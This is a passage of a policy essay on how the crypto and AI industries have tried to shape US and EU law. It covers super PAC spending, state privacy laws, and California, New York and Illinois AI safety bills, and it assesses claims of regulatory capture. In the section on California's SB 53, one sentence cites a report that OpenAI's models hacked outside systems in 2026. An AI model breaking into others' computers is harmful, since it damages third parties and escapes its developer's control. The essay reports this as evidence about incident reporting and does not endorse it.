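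Blocking new bills did not protect the platforms from existing laws. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising market. Both rulings applied a statute from 1890. Meta won a similar case in 2025.

### How companies shaped state privacy laws

California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018 to keep a privacy measure off the ballot. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had paid to put the measure there and agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a law first. Companies that disliked both options had reason to prefer a law passed by the legislature, which can amend its own laws far more easily than a measure approved by voters. In 2020, voters approved a second Mactaggart measure, which created a privacy agency and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose.

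Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist gave State Senator David Marsden, the sponsor of Virginia's 2021 privacy law, the first draft of the bill. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and most follow Virginia's design more closely than California's. In Washington State, a privacy bill that Microsoft supported failed year after year because some Democrats insisted on letting people sue.

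Companies care so much about lawsuits because they can be expensive. Illinois's 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans lets individuals sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2024 legislators sharply limited the damages people could claim but left companies' duties under the law in place. Maryland, however, passed a stricter law that year that bans the sale of sensitive personal data, despite industry objections.

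Amazon's part in Virginia looks like hedging across policies. A company that expects states to act can offer them a mild law, oppose stricter ones, and then argue that a federal law should override them all. But Amazon may simply have wanted one workable set of rules. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether Amazon accepted stronger enforcement when a state offered to keep the rest of the company's draft.

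### How Fairshake chose its targets in 2024

Fairshake's main donors were the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* describes Fairshake's two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, now co-leads Leading the Future, which also has an affiliate for each party.

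Fortune's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024) put the network's funds at $161 million by early June. Coinbase's gift came days after President Biden vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Totals for the whole election range from $134 million in the Center for Political Accountability's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) to $245 million in the headline of Newsio's *Crypto's $245 million campaign finance operation filled airwaves with ads* (2024). The larger figure probably counts money raised and the smaller one money spent. CNBC's figure of $200 million in spending probably also counts money raised.

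Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for the Senate in California. The network spent over $10 million against her, reportedly because it expected her to side with Senator Elizabeth Warren, crypto's best-known critic. White found that one advertisement attacked Porter over three donations from pharmaceutical executives, the largest of them $2,900. The advertisement did not mention crypto. Porter finished third, about 16 points behind second place, so she would probably have lost anyway. Even so, other politicians could see that the industry might spend heavily against them if they opposed it.

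The network spent about $1.3 million on early House races, including support for the Republican Dusty Johnson and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, who were already working on crypto bills. In the autumn it spent more than $10 million each supporting the Democrats Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, who both won.

The crypto industry's largest campaign was in Ohio, against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million supporting Brown's opponent, Bernie Moreno, almost all of it in the month to September 12, according to Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the advertisements mentioned neither crypto nor Brown, and that one promoted Moreno's support for Trump's economic plans. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump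 won by 11.

Fairshake backed Democrats in two close Senate races and a Republican in a third, which is a poor way to choose which party runs the Senate. This gave it friends in both parties, as hedging would, but a donor that only wanted to hedge would not have opposed Brown, who would have kept his committee chairmanship if Democrats had held the Senate. Fairshake's choices fit a policy position combined with deterrence. It is harder to tell how much its spending contributed to its wins. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* points out that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, also spent over $1 million in several of the same races, though not against Brown.

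### The GENIUS Act and the vote that followed

The GENIUS Act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as the tokens they have sold, and to publish monthly reports on those assets. Trump signed it on July 18, 2025. The industry's next goal was a market-structure bill, the Clarity Act, which would settle which agencies oversee the rest of crypto trading.

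| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
| House, earlier market-structure bill, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 |
| Senate, GENIUS Act, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 |
| House, GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 |
| House, Clarity Act, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 |
| Senate, motion to advance the Clarity Act, September 2026 | 49–50 | 0 |

Two Republican senators and 12 Republican representatives voted against the GENIUS Act.

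The Clarity Act needed 60 votes to advance. Four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of them, Thom Tillis, voted no only for procedural reasons, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article in the left-leaning American Prospect. The other three were worried about lending by community banks.

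The crypto bill is over 600 pages long and would give most oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which is far smaller than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quotes a Coinbase executive who called the lack of clear oversight "an abomination". Critics saw the choice of the CFTC as a way to avoid scrutiny.

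The CLARITY Act's text expires when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. In mid-November, Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing that the text closed a loophole Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In a study, a crypto exchange and a data firm described passage before January 3 as possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

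### Whether the money caused the law

Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, link the stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, to the dozens of friendly lawmakers whom crypto money helped elect in 2024. The Senate vote makes it doubtful that the money directly affected the law's passage by changing who won seats. Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin all voted for the bill, but it would still have had 65 votes if opponents had held all three seats.

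Brown, a sceptical chair of the Banking Committee, would have lost that post even if he had been re-elected, because Republicans won 53 Senate seats and would have taken over the committee with 52. Moreno and Gallego joined the committee, where they could influence the text of legislation. If the money changed the outcome, it probably did so mainly in the committee or by influencing senators who were not on the ballot.

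Many lawmakers had agreed with the industry for some time. Lummis and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broad crypto bill in 2022, before Fairshake existed. According to Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, a blog post hostile to the industry, eleven members of the Senate's Democratic caucus, including Schumer, voted in May 2024 for the crypto custody measure that Biden vetoed. The vote came two months after Porter's defeat, so fear of the industry's spending may have played some part.

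Trump's support also makes it harder to judge what the industry's spending achieved. He had called bitcoin a scam in 2021, then promised the industry friendlier regulators during his 2024 campaign. His backing helped unite Republicans behind the GENIUS Act, though the industry had also spent money to win his support. His family's own crypto businesses made the bill harder for Democrats to support. On May 8, 2025, every Democrat present voted to block it, including Gallego, so the $10 million Fairshake had spent to support him had evidently not secured his vote regardless of the bill's terms. Negotiators strengthened some safeguards, and the Senate advanced the bill 11 days later by 66 to 32.

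The most direct measurement comes from Ferguson et al. in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. They found that each $1,000 a legislator received from crypto interests went with a 0.2% rise in the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. For a member equally likely to vote either way, $100,000 would multiply the odds by

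1.002^100 ≈ 1.22,

which raises the chance of a yes from 50% to about 55%. Each additional 1% of households in the district earning over $200,000 went with a 7.4% rise in the odds, as much as about $36,000 of crypto money. More conservative Democrats were also likelier to vote yes.

Those figures miss any deterrent effect on members who received nothing. They may also partly reflect gifts to existing allies, as in other studies of gifts and votes. Crypto executives gave $98,000 to Senator Bill Hagerty, who introduced the act, and $85,300 to Lummis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. Lummis already supported the industry.

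The 2026 vote is harder to explain as the result of industry spending. By September the industry had put far more money into elections than in 2024, and it was still threatening to spend against others as it had against Brown. Yet none of the 18 Democratic senators who had supported the GENIUS Act voted to advance the Clarity Act. Jon Ossoff of Georgia refused even though he was running for re-election in a closely divided state. The bill was different from the one in 2025, and the banks' resistance and the political cost of siding with Trump had also changed. Money may have helped pass the first law when many Democrats were already willing to support it, but it could not overcome these other pressures.

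The crypto industry gained a great deal without Congress. The SEC pursued the industry aggressively under Biden, then changed course under Trump, who chose a former industry adviser to lead the agency. Coinbase and others want a law because the next president could reverse this change.

### The second Brown campaign

In November 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent over $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, said in an interview before the vote that Trump's falling popularity was the main influence on the race (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*).

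The two Ohio races are close to a natural experiment. The industry spent about 60% more against the same candidate in the second race, and the result reversed along with the national mood. The 2024 spending may still have mattered, since that race was decided by under four points. But Trump's 11-point margin in the state probably contributed more to the victory that made Fairshake feared than legislators assumed at the time.

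Fairshake's record elsewhere was similar. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts wins in all 74 races with a likely winner and in 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

The network also became much less balanced. Grigera Naón reports that it spent about $75 million for Republicans, $30 million for Democrats and $36 million against Democrats, plus $13.5 million against an independent in Nebraska. If we count $14.9 million of attacks in Democratic primaries as help for Democrats, the balance fell from 0.93 in early June to about 0.58. White (2026) reports in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that some donors had already moved on to openly pro-Trump groups by the spring.

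That choice is a liability for the industry now that Democrats have won Congress. Brown may be in line to chair the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, the agency the industry wanted as its main regulator. The Center for Political Accountability warned in March that Democrats would be less likely to write rules for an industry that had spent millions to defeat them.

### Crypto and AI compared

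AI donors have closely copied the crypto industry's methods, as the Campaign Legal Center argues, but AI's circumstances in 2026 look more like crypto's in the year it lost than in the year it won.

| | Crypto, 2024–2025 | Crypto, 2026 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | One main network | One main network, with some donors leaving for pro-Trump groups | Rival networks |
| Public attention | Low | Higher, partly because of Trump's family businesses | High |
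| Aim | New federal law | New federal law | Light federal law over the states, or stronger safeguards |
| Opponents | Consumer groups and a few senators | Banks as well | A funded rival network, and local campaigns against data centres |

Crypto companies were on the same side, so they could both promise legislators money and threaten them. In AI, a legislator who angers Leading the Future can hope for help from Public First, as Alex Bores got in Manhattan. This weakens deterrence but doesn't eliminate it, since Bores still lost and few candidates would want such an expensive fight over them.

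Few voters in 2024 cared how a candidate would vote on stablecoins. This helped the crypto industry, because advertisements about the border or drug companies could win votes for a candidate whose position on crypto did no harm. AI is already an issue in places where companies want to build data centres, so opponents there can use AI companies' support against a candidate. Lang and Price report that some progressive Democrats used crypto money against their opponents this way in the 2026 primaries.

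Funded opposition from banks, which compete with crypto firms for customers' money, also changed crypto's prospects. PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) described the September vote as a collision between the two industries. Unlike consumer groups, banks have allies in both parties and branches in most districts. No established industry of that size is fighting AI companies over safety rules, so Public First's money may be a less dependable check on them than the banks' resistance was on crypto.

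Platforms benefited when Congress did nothing, at least until the states acted. Crypto companies needed Congress to pass a law. Anyone who wants to override state AI laws also needs one, because those laws stay in force if a federal bill fails. Leading the Future therefore needs a federal law that overrides state laws, which the platforms failed to get in 2022 and 2024, when bills that would have overridden state privacy laws died despite support from both parties. Companies that want state AI laws to survive need only another deadlock in Congress.

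## Judging whether industry shaped or weakened an AI law

State AI laws stay in force if Congress deadlocks, so their requirements matter. Companies lobbied on these laws while legislators were writing them, and the California and New York laws became weaker during that time. That sequence alone does not show that lobbying weakened the laws or that the public was worse off as a result.

### What counts as capture

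The economist George Stigler gave the suspicion its modern form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. An industry with political power will often prefer limits on new competitors to a subsidy, which newcomers would share. Railways, for example, wanted protection from trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

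Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but most later writing on the subject starts from his article.

Twelve years later, Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such rules win public support. Baptists backed laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote yes. Bootleggers backed the same laws because they made money selling illegal liquor while the bars were shut. In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe could play the Baptists, and large developers who can easily afford to comply could play the bootleggers. But a Sunday closing law may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it, so knowing who backs a rule doesn't settle whether it is good.

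The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things before anyone makes the charge:

- a model of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
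- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry that was meant to cause the shift, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

A company's motive to shape or weaken an AI law is not enough to show that it did so. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, the police would question the son, but a court would not convict him on the argument alone.

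Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *strong capture*, in which the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from *weak capture*, in which industry influence makes a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. They call capture that loosens rules *corrosive capture*, which includes weak enforcement as well as weak texts.

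The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard exceptionally demanding, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Even the US airline regulator of the early 1970s, the best candidate Carpenter and Moss could find, does not clearly meet it. Applying the standard strictly will miss some real capture. That is still the safer error for AI laws that are only a year or two old, because hardly anyone has enforced them yet and their effects are mostly guesses.

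### How to check a law

The evidence for an AI law is mostly public, and one can work through it in four steps.

1. Put the bill's versions side by side and list each clause that changed, including those that became stricter.
2. Match each change to a request. Company letters are the best source because they name clauses. Committee analyses list supporters and opponents. Lobbying reports show who worked on a bill but seldom what they wanted.
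3. Ask who gains from each change: all developers, the largest ones, small ones, or the public.
4. Ask what would have happened without the lobbying. Other people may have made the same request, the governor may have insisted on the change, or the bill's author may have put the clause in to bargain it away.

The fourth step is the hardest because nobody can observe what the law would have said without the lobbying. The closest substitute is usually a similar law in another state or a draft written before the lobbying began.

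### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, test the models for the ability to cause mass casualties or great damage, and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee, a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the developers' yearly certifications.

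The bill became stricter before it was weakened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that added outside audits from 2028 and removed an exemption from some of the duties. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would not support the bill as it stood. The letter asked for 15 changes.

Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for a group that campaigned for the bill, lists the changes. They include about ten of Anthropic's fifteen requests, in whole or in part. The table follows six of the fifteen through to SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

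| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main powers moved to an existing agency | No such body |
| Before any harm, punish only missing plans, false statements and imminent danger | Fines only after harm or in imminent danger, though courts could still order a company to stop | Fines for breaking the duties to publish, report and be honest |
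| Let the quality of a safety plan count in court after a catastrophe | Added | No rule on liability |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Kept | Absent |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Kept 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Lighter duties for contractors | Left out |

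Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's new text was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted. It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain.

Some August changes went against the companies. Guidance for auditors became binding, the board overseeing the new rules grew from five members to nine, and developers had to publish redacted audit reports. They also had to publish their safety plans, though Anthropic had asked for that. Wiener's office had also heard from startups, academics and open-source programmers, who wanted some of the same changes as Anthropic. For example, both startups and larger companies had complained about a clause that required uniform prices for computing power, so its removal is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence in particular.

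Other requests are better evidence because they concerned only companies as large as Anthropic. Few startups had reason to care how the state would treat a safety plan for a $100 million model.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 altogether. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a letter that it preferred federal rules, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A letter like this cannot be matched to changes in the bill's text and can only have affected whether the bill became law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also opposed the bill, asking Newsom to veto it.

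The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk supported it, although his AI company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and would probably have had to comply, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi criticised it. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

The veto of SB 1047 is hard to credit to the companies alone, because others had objected to the bill too. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had substantial problems after the August amendments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was put to a risky use.

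Newsom's objection to the size threshold does not fully explain his veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. But SB 53 put a lighter burden on the companies it covered, which suggests that the burden had mattered more to him than he admitted in his veto message, though it does not show whose arguments persuaded him.

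### The law that replaced it

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their final report in June 2025 stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around safety plans that developers would have to publish.

That July draft is a useful baseline because Wiener wrote it after the experts had reported and before the last round of lobbying. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) could list 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

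- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- let companies send their assessments of models in internal use to the state in confidence, with no public version

Committee staff rarely write down the reason for so many changes. This sentence meets much of the third part of the Carpenter and Moss standard, though it doesn't name the companies responsible. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

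The second part of the standard is harder to judge. A few of the changes are easy to defend. The law no longer treats a fall in a company's share price as property damage, and it doesn't hold a developer responsible for information that anyone could find elsewhere. The higher revenue threshold spares smaller developers the most expensive duties, whereas Stigler would predict a barrier to newcomers. But it fits his observation that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the government divided up oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received allocations equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%.

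The change to incident reports is harder to defend. Suppose a company's models break into another firm's computers, hurt nobody and do $5 million in damage. Under SB 53 this would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The company would have to report it only if the models had also deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026. An incident register should collect early warnings like this.

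The maximum fine also fell. SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum first fine would have been $100 million, a hundred times the SB 53 limit. But regulators would have more occasions to fine a company under SB 53, because a company can break it simply by failing to publish its plan, while SB 1047 allowed fines only after harm or in imminent danger.

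The law is also weaker than Anthropic's published position on one point. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could publish very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It recommended stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 has no such rule, but Anthropic supported it anyway.

If the public interest is a lower risk of disaster at a reasonable cost, SB 53 looks like weak capture at most. California had no law of this kind before, and companies now have to publish a plan and follow it. Establishing strong capture would require evidence that the law does net harm, perhaps by making the public believe that somebody is checking the plans. Enforcement is up to the state's attorney general (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so a long run of ignored breaches would strengthen the case for strong capture.

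Even the narrowed bill was not unanimous. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with wording from California's new law, and in December she and the sponsors agreed on a compromise between the two versions.

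| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | Developers with revenue over $500m | Developers that spent over $100m on training | Developers with revenue over $500m |
| Main duties | Safety plan, tests, ability to shut down, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
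| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, 30% if repeated | $1m | $10m, $30m if repeated | $1m, $3m if repeated |
| Company positions | OpenAI against, Anthropic cautiously for | Anthropic for, trade associations against or seeking changes | Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised its breadth | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |

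The governor's changes removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing a dangerous model, the only duty in the bill that could have stopped a product. They also cut the fines by 90%. The final law kept the tight deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Leading the Future backs this version, despite its campaign against the bill's co-author, Alex Bores.

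Industry groups had asked for changes, but Hochul had another reason to copy California. Matching rules in two large states are easier for companies to follow and harder for Congress to dismiss as a patchwork. She might have chosen California's text even without lobbying in New York. In that case, the companies would still have influenced New York's law through California's, since the $500 million threshold and the $1 million fine were both among California's last-minute concessions. Counting the two laws as separate examples of capture would therefore overstate the evidence.

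Illinois is a counterexample to capture, which requires a repeated shift towards the industry. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, during the most expensive campaign the AI industry had ever run. The law resembles the other two but makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California's legislature had dropped ten months before the signing. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

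### What Congress tried, and the accord that came first

The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws come closest to what Carpenter and Moss mean by corrosive capture. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for federal preemption, though Anthropic opposed the ban. Carpenter and Moss note that officials in the George W. Bush administration favoured preemption as a way to deregulate. From the 1990s, federal bank regulators had ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks.

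The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again in December through the yearly defence bill and failed. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, and the industry's money could not overcome their opposition. The failed attempt at capture still shows intent, but it did not change any rule.

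The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, offers states concessions in exchange for overriding some of their AI laws. For three years, it would set aside state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but leave alone laws on how people use them. Roll Call reports that it would also "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft would also override California's rule on disclosing training data and part of its rule on watermarks.

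The federal draft takes several of its terms from California, including its coverage of developers with over $500 million in revenue and its definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. However, its fine is up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The draft's penalty is far stricter than those in the laws it would replace.

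Brad Carson, who helps run Public First and heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it turns the present minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft protected too little to justify overriding the states. Both objections depend on what states would otherwise do. The federal fines would be a clear gain if no state were going to pass anything stronger in the next three years, but that already looks doubtful, since Illinois passed its audit rule a few weeks later.

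A group of senators wants to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would again override state laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody can compare versions yet. They mainly disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. The testing clause deserves the closest reading, because the power to block models would do little if companies could choose who tests them.

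On September 29, before Congress had passed anything, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for the companies to adopt four kinds of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

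Nobody can be fined under the accord, so it has almost no strictness of its own, and its effect depends on whether it delays a law. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected. Similarly, a company may have signed the accord hoping to avoid a law, but the evidence would be what its lobbyists told the senators afterwards.

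### Delay without party money in Europe

Companies give parties very little in the European Union, where a single donor may give a European political party no more than €18,000 a year. Technology companies lobby instead. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence, put their yearly lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November. In 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to postpone most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

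The companies got most of the delay they asked for, but the technical standards that firms needed to comply were also late, and the US government was pressing Europe to relax its technology rules. The Commission might have postponed even if no company had asked it to. The delay also didn't affect the rules for the most powerful models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on schedule. These rules presume that a model poses a serious risk if its training used 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

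Companies had lobbied on that part of the Act earlier. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had pushed, with some success, against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The French and German governments later argued for weaker duties on developers like Mistral, but binding rules still passed. If companies can win a long delay in Europe through letters, meetings and friendly governments, a similar delay in the United States would not show that campaign money caused it.

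### What researchers have found so far

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried most about capture that leads to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others.

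The interviews record the informed opinions of a small group, and in 2024 there were hardly any AI rules for companies to capture. Researchers can use the interviews to decide where to look, but not to show that a company made any law worse. Few of the channels of influence involve campaign donations, so most would not appear in spending records.

Later work examines documents more directly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually open to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise have to get it from those companies. SB 1047 is a small example of this problem. Anthropic supported its request for a 15-day deadline with its own experience of releasing models, and legislators had few other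 sources to check that claim against.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, preferring to exploit existing rules. It expects an AI regulator to face more pressure from other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and health care providers.

### The charge against Anthropic

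In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that California's law exempted companies with revenue under $500 million and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a much tougher federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called this proposal regulatory capture too.

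In 2024, Anthropic lobbied for the opposite of what the charge claims. A company trying to shut out newcomers would want the rules to cover smaller companies. Anthropic asked California to let officials raise the size threshold, which would have exempted more competitors. It also asked for longer deadlines, fewer whistleblower rights and no new regulator, which would have lightened its own duties. If any charge fits Anthropic's letter, it is the milder one of corrosive influence, because the company helped to remove powers that might have made SB 1047 more effective.

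The 2026 plan needs a separate explanation because in it Anthropic supports something it opposed two years earlier, giving the government power to intervene before any harm occurs. Anthropic may have changed its mind on the schedule it had announced, since Amodei wrote in August 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had established good practices. Or it may have grown rich enough to afford such rules, since fixed costs such as testing burden large developers less than small ones, just as the cost of compliance staff burdens large banks less than small ones.

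Amodei's rivals Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported his call for a slowdown in September, which complicates both explanations. They would be unlikely to do so if the plan mainly helped Anthropic beat them. But all the leading companies could gain from a rule that slowed their race and made it harder for others to join. Yandle's theory fits that possibility better than a plot by one company does, and it would leave open whether the slowdown was good for the public.

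The plan does not yet meet the Carpenter and Moss standard for capture, because no law has moved towards it. The charge also assumes that the plan would leave the public worse off, which people who fear powerful AI dispute. Sacks would need to show that the risks are too small to justify the delay, or that a less burdensome rule would reduce them as much.

A bill based on the plan would make the question easier to answer. If developers had to wait before building on any model above a fixed level of ability, the rule would protect the companies already past that level, because they would have escaped a delay that every follower faced. If the wait applied only to whoever was furthest ahead, it would slow Anthropic and its closest rivals the most and let smaller companies catch up. A threshold that rose as the technology improved would have a similar effect, as would public money for the tests,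 since large companies would lose their advantage in paying for them. It would be hard to accuse a company of wanting a barrier if it asked for the clauses that help smaller companies, or accepted them when legislators added them.

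## Forecasting whether AI safety rules will last

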